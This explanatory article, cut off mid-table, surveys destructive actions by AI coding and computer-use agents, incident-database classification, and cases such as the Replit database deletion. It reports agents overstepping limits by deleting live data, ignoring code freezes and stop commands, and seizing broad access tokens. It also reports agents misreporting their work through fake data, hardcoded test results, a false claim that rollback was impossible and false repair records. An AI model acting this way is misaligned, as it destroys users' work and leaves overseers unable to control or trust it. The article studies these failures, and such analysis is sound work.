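# Destructive actions by AI coding and computer-use agents, and how incident records classify them

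## What are AI coding and computer-use agents, and what is a destructive side effect?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's task by repeatedly choosing tools to call and acting on the results. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads and edits code and runs commands in a terminal, a database or a cloud account. A computer-use agent operates applications, files, mail or web pages as a person would, by clicking and typing. A chat assistant returns only text, so nothing happens to anyone's files until a person acts on it.

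Since 2024, users and companies have reported agents deleting live databases, wiping drives and emptying mailboxes during ordinary work. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, which are a natural starting point for studying how often such losses happen and why.

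### The agent loop

Suppose a user starts a coding agent in a Downloads folder and asks it to sort the PDFs into one folder per year. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, the name of the current folder, and the user's request.

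The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it would probably request `ls`, the command that lists a folder's files. The harness runs the command, adds the list of files to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. The model can then request `mkdir` to create the year folders and `mv` to move the files into them. The harness also sends back the output of each of these commands, including any error messages. The loop ends when the model returns a plain message, perhaps that it has sorted 61 PDFs into four folders, and control returns to the user. Bolin calls this whole process one turn, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls.

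The model's only information about the folder is the text that comes back. If one subfolder is really a link to a drive that the whole office shares, and the listing does not show this, nothing in the prompt marks those files as other people's. The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. As a conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. An early instruction such as "don't delete anything" could therefore be lost.

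A computer-use agent runs the same loop using screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Computer use*, the model receives a screenshot and returns a list of actions, such as clicks and keystrokes. The harness carries them out in order and sends back a new screenshot.

### Permission settings

A permission setting determines what checks apply to a command after the model requests it and before it runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the options in Claude Code. In manual mode, the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent can read files and propose changes but not edit. In accept-edits mode, the agent can edit files in the working folder and run a few common file commands there without asking. These commands include `mkdir` and `mv`, so the sorting task would finish without a prompt, but they also include `rm`, which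 deletes files. A bypass mode turns off nearly all checks. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as too risky.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. By default, the sandbox lets Codex write only in the current project folder and blocks network access. The distinction is useful because a tired user can approve a bad command, whereas a sandbox that excludes the office drive protects it whether or not anyone is paying attention. Users can switch off both with one flag, which has the alias `--yolo`.

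Asking the user for approval provides little protection, according to Anthropic's figures. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

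Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so the experiment lacked the caution that engineers have at work from knowing their systems. Even so, the gap is very wide. Auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and current versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan unless the user, the organisation or the type of session requires a different mode.

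The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Real cases may be harder than staged ones. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

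### Credentials, live systems and backups

An agent in a terminal can run any command that its user could run. How much it can do with those commands depends on the credentials it can reach, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens that prove to another system that a request is legitimate. An access token is a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The service usually checks the token but not who is using it or why.

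Developers often keep access tokens in a plain text file in the project folder, where an agent can read them. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other tokens to try. If one of those tokens permits deletion, the agent gains that ability without anyone having decided to grant it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex avoids part of this problem by removing stored secrets before the agent starts work.

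Most software companies run at least two copies of their system: production, the live one that customers depend on, and staging, a copy for testing. The same commands work on both, and often the only visible difference is an address in a settings file. Some projects do not separate them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the Replit loss as an offline test in which the preview, test and production versions of a small application share one database. The project's automated tests recreate one of the database's tables each time they run, so an agent that fixes a minor bug and then runs the tests to check its work, as a careful programmer would, deletes 1,206 live records.

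Whether anyone can recover such records depends on the command and on any safeguards set up beforehand. On a desktop, a deleted file usually goes to a bin, but `rm` in a terminal skips the bin. Dropping a database table deletes every row in it. `terraform destroy` removes the servers, networks and databases that a configuration describes, which may be a company's entire live system. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can undo the edit. Anthropic states that these snapshots do not cover actions on databases, other remote services or deployments.

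The main remedy for those is a backup, a copy made earlier and stored elsewhere. Restoring a nightly backup still loses the day's work, and a backup offers no protection against an agent whose token can also delete it. Auto mode's default rules therefore block production migrations (changes to the structure of a live database), mass deletion of cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, among many other things.

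### Destructive side effects, and what news reports mix with them

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something of value, whether or not anyone can later restore it. Users ask for many destructive actions, such as dropping an obsolete table. An out-of-scope action goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. It may be harmless, as when an agent reformats a file that the user didn't mention.

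A destructive side effect occurs when an agent, during a legitimate task and with no attacker involved, destroys something that nobody asked it to destroy. (AI safety researchers have stricter definitions of a side effect and of the related idea of unsafe exploration, in which a system does harm by trying an action whose consequences it does not yet know.) For example, after sorting the Downloads folder, the agent might delete `lease (1).pdf` because it looks like a duplicate of `lease.pdf`, when it is actually the signed copy. In accept-edits mode, the agent would delete the file without asking first.

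News reports tend to group destructive side effects with several other kinds of event. If the user finds the Downloads folder empty, the agent may have deleted the files while tidying, which is a destructive side effect. But one of the PDFs may have contained a hidden command to delete everything. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Someone with access to the computer may also have told the agent, out of spite, to wipe the folder, which is deliberate misuse. Or a file-syncing program may have had an ordinary bug, with no model involved. The user loses the same files in each case, but the remedies have little in common. For example, a filter that detects injected instructions would not prevent the deletion during tidying, because that case involves no such instructions.

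*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions in its catalogue of agent failures, with separate codes for prompt injection, misuse, conventional software vulnerabilities and autonomous action without an adversary. Wang and colleagues collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 onwards and found 72 eligible ones that had caused real-world harm. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Prompt injection did, however, account for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products.

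These counts include only incidents that came to light, so they miss attacks that went unnoticed. Language models also assigned the labels. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first results, it agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66 of them. The figure of 62 might therefore change somewhat, but only a large error would make attacks the majority. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and he could be right about future danger even if accidents account for most of the reported harm so far.

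Press reports sometimes blame an agent when none was at fault. Wang and colleagues cite a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. They had to correct details in 76 of the 253 incidents they collected. Classifications based on press coverage can therefore contain similar errors.

### The incident databases

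An incident record is one entry in a database of AI incidents, and it may draw on several news reports of the same event. A code is a label on the record, chosen from a fixed list, that describes something about the incident, such as its cause or the type of harm. Codes let readers filter and count records without reading them all.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of incident records built from published reports. Annotators can classify incidents using two optional schemes. With CSET, named after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they distinguish harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred, and judge how autonomous the system was. With GMF, they relate a system's goals and methods to the known or potential causes of its failure.

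The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM). The monitor automatically collects news stories, groups those about the same event, and classifies them by harm, severity, the people affected and geography. It covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

Human editors of the AIAAIC repository select incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation from public sources. They classify each entry by its risks and harms, its sector, the system involved and that system's governance.

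The MIT taxonomy sorts AI risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Incident Tracker automatically classifies many AIID records using this taxonomy and a second scheme for causes, giving those events a different set of codes.

Kumar and colleagues compared whether the standard fields of these four resources capture how an agent came to do harm: which tools it had, how independently it acted, what triggered the event, and whether a safeguard held. They rated AIID as partial because of its optional schemes, and found that the other three don't explicitly require this information. They had some reason to find a gap, since they were presenting a registry of their own and their employer sells agent-security products. Their comparison also covers only standard fields, and a database without such a field may still describe the mechanism in the text of a record.

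Can someone searching these databases find and count the cases in which an agent destroyed something nobody asked it to touch? A record might describe a database deletion in full but carry only a general code such as "malfunction" or "lack of robustness". An incident in which a self-driving car misread a road sign could carry the same code, so a researcher who filtered by it would have to read every entry to tell the two kinds of incident apart.

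## What happened in the Replit incident of July 2025?

Replit runs a website where people build and host software by describing what they want to a coding agent. Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for founders of business-software companies. In July 2025 he set out to build a commercial app on Replit in 30 days without hiring a developer or writing code himself, an approach enthusiasts call vibe coding. He posted about the trial on X from 10 to 22 July, and most of what the public knows about the incident comes from those posts and their screenshots.

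### The week before the deletion

The trial began well, and Lemkin had a prototype within a few hours. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) quotes him as happily "locked in" after three and a half days on his next project. By then he owed $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a day-by-day chronology of the posts, dates the first problems to 13 July. The app stopped working, the same bugs kept coming back, and the agent began adding invented people to the database, which it also overwrote without asking. More invented data turned up the next day, so on 15 July Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to protect what already worked. On 16 July the agent wrote that some of its test results came from hardcoded data, values typed into the program in place of the real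 ones, which can let a test pass even when the app doesn't work.

By 17 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin was complaining that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". Around this time he also tried and failed to roll the code back to an earlier working version. JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, recounts that he then ordered a code freeze and went to bed. The next day the agent rewrote some of the app's core pages and improved them. It isn't clear whether Lemkin had lifted the freeze by then, had approved those changes one at a time, or was watching the agent ignore his order.

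A freeze on Replit was only an instruction typed into the chat, so it worked only as long as the agent followed it. The agent could still reach the database. According to SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, nobody could enforce a true freeze on the platform as Replit had built it.

### The deletion and the recovery

According to Rebholz, Lemkin found the database empty in the early hours of 18 July, after working late. In an early message quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent told him that the system had worked when he last logged in. Lemkin then asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze.

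In messages partly reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent said that it had deleted the records of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. It said it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, despite a directive to make no more changes without explicit approval. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of the damage, it answered 95 out of 100.

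The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. This was false. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while HackerNoon's *AI coding assistants learn some manners with read only mode* credits Replit. Both could be right if Lemkin triggered a restore that relied on Replit's stored copies. None of the main accounts reports a permanent loss of records. However, a rollback also discards any work done since the last checkpoint, so some recent work on the app may have been lost.

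The Stack pointed out that Replit's beginner documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, and suggested that Lemkin should have read it. That is partly fair, but his attempt to roll back the code had failed only a day or so earlier, so he had some reason to believe the agent when it told him rollback couldn't help. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database, because the claim was wrong. Replit had confirmed the deletion, however, so he probably meant the claim that the data was permanently lost.

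Lemkin went back to work on 19 July. On 20 July he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and seconds later, by his account, the agent violated another freeze. He also found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program) wouldn't delete a database. On 22 July he said he would still keep using Replit, partly because he now knew it.

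### What Replit confirmed and what it did not

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion on 20 July. In a post that SFist reproduces, he wrote that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He also said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which supports Lemkin's complaint about the bad advice on rollback.

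Masad was less specific about the freeze. He wrote that Replit had heard the "pain" over code freezes and was working on a mode for planning without changes. He thereby acknowledged that users had a problem, but his statement doesn't establish what Lemkin told the agent or when. The only evidence for that is Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and The Stack notes that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

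The best-known detail in Lemkin's account is that he told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", but it is unclear what "this" referred to. SaaStr's account ties the eleven warnings to the freeze. However, the remark comes from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, and in The Register's report it directly follows a passage about invented people. He may have been telling the agent not to make up data, a different and possibly earlier instruction.

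The stated reason for the deletion comes entirely from the agent, which said that database queries came back empty, it "panicked", and it ran a destructive command. SaaStr repeats this as fact without producing a log. But the agent was replying to an angry user whose question already contained the accusation, and a language model can produce a plausible motive without having any record of one. If the queries did come back empty, something else may have been wrong with the database before the command ran. The trouble with unit tests suggests that a routine test run may have cleared the tables instead, and Wang and colleagues based their offline version of the incident on that idea. Neither explanation is backed by a published command history.

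The figures for the size of the loss also come from the agent's messages, although SaaStr, which could have checked them, uses the same figures. The agent's claim to have destroyed "months of work" seems odd for a project in its ninth day. The most likely explanation is that the contacts were older than the app. Fast Company's report, which Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes, describes Lemkin as building a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. The Stack doubts that such a quickly built project deserved to be called "production". Masad used the word without reservation, but it is unclear how many people relied on the app at the time.

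Masad also promised a refund and a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. (Gil's article makes clear that the agent deleted a database, so the headline is wrong about the codebase.) It is uncertain whether Replit ever published the post-mortem. The closest candidate is a short Replit post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) lists among the company's blog posts. The post names Lemkin's case, but Plushcap's summary of it describes new features and includes no account of which commands the agent ran or why.

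### When the agent invented the people

Rebholz records that the agent had invented people by 13 July, five days before the deletion, and Gil also places them by the fourth day of the trial. These dates don't support retellings in which the agent filled the database with fictional people after the deletion to hide it. SFist, for example, says the agent covered up the incident by fabricating reports and user data.

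The figure of 4,000 comes from the same LinkedIn video as the eleven warnings. The Register lists the 4,000 fictional records among the agent's "other errors" and gives no date for them. In the video, Lemkin mentions "a weekend of vibe hacking", which could mean 12 and 13 July, when the first invented people appeared, or the weekend after the deletion, so it is unclear when the agent created these records. The agent had begun inventing people well before the deletion, so it could not have started doing so to conceal it.

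Rebholz says the agent added the fake people to help it resolve bugs, and Gil reports that it also built a fake algorithm to make the app appear to work. This is plausible, because an app that is supposed to display executives can look finished even if the executives don't exist. Lemkin accused the agent of a cover-up, but his complaint about fake data concerned bugs. He separately wrote on 18 July that it "hid and lied about" the deletion, and reporters could easily have conflated the two accusations. The only specific falsehood these accounts document after the deletion is the claim that nobody could recover the data.

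### Replit's fixes

Until that July, a Replit app used a single database for both testing and live data. An answer on the company's user forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, had told a worried customer that the platform didn't directly allow two databases. Lemkin said he had never given the agent permission to touch production data and hadn't known it could. In its account, SaaStr admits to one mistake, which was never imagining that the preview and live versions shared a database.

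An advantage of the shared database was that the live app immediately had any column the agent added to a table. With two databases, somebody has to repeat each structural change in the live copy without damaging the data there. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit gave this job to an existing tool called drizzle-kit, and describes the approach as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. The agent therefore doesn't have to improvise changes to live tables.

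Masad announced the separation of the development and live databases on 20 July, and Replit released it in beta, for new apps first. HackerNoon dates the release to 21 July. By default, the agent could work only on the development database. This is the most important fix, because it protects live records even when the agent disregards an instruction.

Replit's separation of development and production databases still has gaps. SaaStr understood that Replit would move existing apps to the new arrangement automatically, but *Development and production*, part of Replit's current documentation, says that users with older databases have to turn the option on themselves. It also says that on the newer infrastructure, Replit creates the production database when the user publishes the app. Someone who loads real contacts into an app before publishing it can therefore keep them only in the development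 database, where the agent works.

The other measures were smaller. Replit improved the agent's access to documentation so that it would be more likely to give correct advice about recovery. It also promoted a one-click restore of the entire project, including the database, though its documentation had described much the same feature before the incident. Replit later released the planning mode as Plan Mode, which lets a user discuss the project with the agent without changing any code. SaaStr had welcomed the idea but doubted that it would amount to a real freeze. That doubt seems right, because a user who wants the agent to fix one page and leave everything else alone has to let it make changes, and must then rely on it to follow instructions again.

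### Four failures in one episode

The deletion was one of four failures in Lemkin's trial, and Replit's fixes addressed them unevenly. Separate databases would probably have prevented the loss of live records, but they would not have made the agent respect the freeze, which even a harmless change would have violated. Better access to documentation is relevant to the false advice about rollback, which destroyed nothing but could have led Lemkin to give up on recoverable data. None of the announced measures directly addressed the invented people and test results, although that problem had lasted longest.

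The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists these events as one incident, dated 18 July. The incident's description mentions the deletion, the repeated instructions, the fabricated results and the false claim about rollback. An annotator limited to one code could justify "false information" as easily as "loss of data".

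## What other cases have been reported since 2024?

Three days after Lemkin found his database empty, a user of Google's coding agent lost a folder of files. Similar reports have kept appearing, and the cases below run from July 2025 to September 2026. Most became public when the person who lost the data posted about it on Reddit, X or a support forum, and news sites then repeated the post.

The details of these cases are hard to check. Wang and colleagues checked each incident in their collection against the most detailed source they could open. Most of their corrections were to numbers, dates or model names. But the most detailed source is sometimes the victim's own account, so an incident can pass this check even if nobody else saw what happened.

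### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta lost files in July 2025 while comparing Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, with Claude Code. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, he is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who is not a developer and was trying out vibe coding. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July.

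Gupta had started the agent in a folder he kept for such experiments. He asked it to rename the folder "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files into "anuraag_xyz project". According to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), a copy of a Winbuzzer article, the agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in and proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.

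The first command was `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. In a file path, `..` means the folder one level up, so the new folder would have been next to the old one. Gupta believes this command failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked.

The second command was `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` stands for every file in the current folder. The Windows `move` command puts a file inside the destination if it is an existing folder, but if nothing of that name exists, it gives the file that name. Gupta's theory is that Windows gave each file in turn the name "anuraag_xyz project", overwriting the previous one each time, until only the last file was left.

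The `*` covers files but not subfolders, so the agent found the subfolders still in place and tried to move them separately. Gupta then looked for the new folder, couldn't find it, and asked the agent to reverse the moves. This failed too, and the agent told him that it had lost his data. It had tried to send the files outside the project folder, and it added that its security settings prevented it from searching there.

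Gupta's theory may well be wrong. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and had produced the analysis with AI's help. Readers on the forum Hacker News disputed it, in a discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. One objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto one name and prints "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another pointed out that the overwriting should have left a single file called "anuraag_xyz project", which doesn't appear in the output Gupta published. A third suggested that the new folder did exist and that the agent later looked for it in the wrong place. In that case the files might still have been on Gupta's computer, one level up.

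Gupta posted what he described as the full session, so outsiders can read the commands, which is unusual among these cases. The commands don't show where the files went, however. On any of these explanations, the agent moved files without first checking that the destination existed, which it could have done with one command to list the parent folder. A backslash after the folder's name would also have helped, because Windows then reports an error if the folder is missing instead of renaming the file, as one of the Hacker News readers showed. None of the accounts mentions Gupta recovering his files, but the loss was probably small because he had set the folder up for experiments.

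Gupta ended his account by saying he was ready to pay for Claude because it wouldn't accidentally delete his files. Several readers replied that Claude had deleted theirs. One had asked Claude Code to remove a function, and it deleted the whole file. Another had asked for a different approach to a database change, and it deleted the database. Most of these readers lost little because they had saved versions in Git, which most developers use to record the history of their code. Losses of this size seldom reach the news, so the published cases probably overrepresent people without a working backup.

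### Deletions that hit the wrong files

On 27 November 2025, Google's coding editor Antigravity was clearing a project's cache, a store of temporary files that programs can recreate. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The `rmdir` command removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. Because the path was only the drive letter, Windows deleted everything on the D: drive.

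The user, known publicly as Tassos M, said recovery attempts had largely failed. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating, but this did not confirm the cause. The details of the command come from the user's description.

Users of Cursor, Anysphere's coding editor, have described very similar losses on its support forum. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the user had asked the agent to move a project folder to the D: drive and had turned on auto-run, which let it run commands without approval. The move succeeded. The agent then tried, without being asked, to delete the empty folder left behind, but a quoting error turned its command into `rmdir /s /q C:\`.

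The user blames the quotation marks. A path that contains spaces needs quotation marks around it, and in this case the whole command was already inside another pair. If the program that reads the command matches the marks up wrongly, it can cut the path short, here to the bare drive letter. Windows deleted about 200 GB, including most of the installed software, and the user had to reinstall the operating system. (The post has free space on the drive falling from 400 GB to 200 GB. Deleting files increases free space, so the two figures are probably the wrong way round.)

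The user in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* also blames broken quoting. The agent only needed to delete one add-on folder for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, but it started from the top of the D: drive and deleted games and other files too. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, the agent tried to delete a folder it had seen in Git, and the user lost 1 TB of work files.

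All three are bug reports by individual users, who had no obvious way to prove them. But two describe the same fault in the same command. That fault would also fit the Antigravity deletion, although the AI Incident Database includes no reason for the shortened path.

An agent can also delete the wrong files when the path is correct. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes the task as eleven repairs to software for analysing historical data on stock options. The developer had told the agent to make copies, test the repairs on them, and leave the originals alone.

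The first ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, and the old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other places on the disk. These pointed to the project's live files. The agent's clean-up followed the junctions and deleted the live files, whereas a safe clean-up would have removed the junctions without touching their targets. The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

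The clean-up also destroyed most of the project's Git data. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. Regularly copying the Git data to a service such as GitHub would have preserved at least the copied versions, and commenters mocked the developer for not doing this. Some suggested recovery software or Windows' built-in shadow copies, but TechRadar doesn't report whether either worked.

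The developer has since deleted the post. TechRadar's later article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, gives the duration as 103 seconds and puts "allegedly" in the headline. The file counts add up and the mechanism is plausible, but the account depends on one person.

### Commands that reached live systems

Of these losses, the one at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, has the most detailed account by its owner. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how Claude Code destroyed the course platform on the evening of 26 February 2026 while he was using the agent to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

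The course platform already ran on AWS, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written configuration. Claude recommended a separate setup for the new website, but he added the site to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Changes to the new site and to the live platform then went through the same configuration.

Terraform records everything it has created in a state file. When it applies a configuration, it creates whatever is missing from that file. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began to build the whole platform again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

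He then asked the agent to identify the new resources and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, but he didn't notice the replacement. It then said it would use `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the resources through AWS.

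Grigorev thought this was logical because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the command run. But `terraform destroy` removes what the state file lists, and the file now listed the live platform. The command deleted the database, servers, load balancers and private network.

The missing state file explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the agent put the old state file back before running `terraform destroy`. With the new file still in place, the command should have removed only the duplicates. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which doesn't account for the agent's later change of state file.

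Grigorev expected to find a snapshot of the database from 2 a.m. that day. AWS's event log showed that one had existed, but he couldn't open it, and AWS confirmed that the request had deleted the snapshots along with the database. Around midnight he upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

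He was lucky, because the recovery depended on a copy that he hadn't known about and couldn't reach. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, restores one every night as a test, and runs Terraform commands himself. His post contains a timeline but not the agent's full log. Still, it is an unusually strong source, because he had access to every system involved and mostly describes his own mistakes.

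Two months later, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, suffered a similar loss. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment. Techzine reports that the agent ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it without asking. It used an access token that was intended for a limited purpose but gave broad control over PocketOS's systems at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

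The agent used that token to send Railway a request to delete a volume, the unit of storage that held the live database. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. It also stored the backups on the same volume, so the request deleted both the database and its backups. The most recent remaining restore point was months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, its customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

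In early reports, Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from the previous few months, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* estimated the gap at three months. But according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, Railway later helped recover data and improved its safeguards. It is unclear how complete that recovery was, but totals that still count three months of data as lost are probably out of date.

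Railway helped with the recovery, which supports Crane's account that the deletion took place. The evidence for why it happened is weaker, because much of it comes from the agent's own explanation afterwards. The agent listed safety rules and said it had broken them all. One of the rules, as quoted by HotHardware, forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. The deletion went through Railway and didn't involve Git, so that rule did not literally apply. Crane did say that the quoted rules were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project. The agent's explanation is therefore better evidence of what its instructions were than of why it deleted the volume.

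Crane's post also mentions a user who asked an agent to find duplicate articles and then watched a dissertation, applications and personal files disappear. HotHardware repeats this in one sentence that gives no name, date or product, so there is too little detail to assess the case.

In July 2026, an agent emptied a website's live database with a harmless-sounding command, according to a Reddit post that Antipov (2026) summarises in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. A developer was reworking the comparison pages of the site, a personal project, with Claude Opus 5, and had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure.

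The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To compare database structures, Prisma can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds by replaying the project's recorded changes in order. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and started to rebuild it from an outdated set of changes.

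All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews, 21 comparisons and almost 130 entries about tools. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely, because the outdated changes did not include them. The developer restored much of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

The word "diff" normally means a comparison that changes nothing, so a user could easily approve this command. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would miss it. Antipov recommends requiring confirmation for `prisma migrate` commands. That would have interrupted this one, but the user would still have had to notice the wrong address. As in the junctions case, the only original source is the developer's post.

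### Ignored instructions and unrequested changes

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that can act in a user's accounts. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave it access to her Gmail. She had first tried it on a test account, where it worked correctly, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a Russian-language article mainly about the junction case. On her main account, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued despite her commands to stop.

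The size of the mailbox may explain why the assistant followed its instructions on the test account but stopped following them on the real one. A large number of emails can fill the context window, and the harness may then lose an early instruction when it summarises the conversation. A small test account might never fill the window. A lost instruction doesn't explain why the assistant carried on after Yue told it to stop, since those commands were new.

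The article doesn't report how many emails she recovered or distinguish the deleted ones from the archived ones, which Gmail only removes from the inbox. The successful trial is more useful to other users because it shows how little a test on a small account can reveal about how an agent will behave on a full one.

Agents can also damage the project they are asked to change. In *Gemini Broke A Live Portal For 33 Minutes, Deleted 28,745 Code Lines*, Bondarev (2026) relays a Reddit post by a developer who had asked Google's Gemini 3.5 to close some gaps in a web portal's login checks. The job required changing about 70 lines across eight functions in three files. The agent allegedly deleted 28,745 lines of working code, and the portal was down for 33 minutes.

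The developer also accused the agent of producing false records of repairing the damage. If that is true, the case resembles the Replit agent's false statement about rollback. The portal evidently came back online, but the only evidence for the rest is again a single Reddit post.

Some out-of-scope actions destroy nothing. Wang and colleagues report that the Australian government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. They describe no deletion or other damage. An agent that enters a restricted area has exceeded its task, and the access itself may be the harm, even when no data needs to be restored.

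### Table of cases

The table includes the Replit deletion for comparison. "Unknown" means that the accounts discussed here don't settle the point.

| Case and date | Task | What the agent did | What the user lost | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an app | Deleted the live database during a code freeze | Records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies | Restored through rollback | User's posts and screenshots; company confirmed the deletion |
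| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Rename a folder and move its files | Moved files without checking that the destination existed | Files in a test folder | None reported | User's account and posted session; cause in dispute |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Clear a project's cache | Ran a deletion on the whole D: drive | Contents of the drive | Largely failed | User's account; Google said it was investigating |
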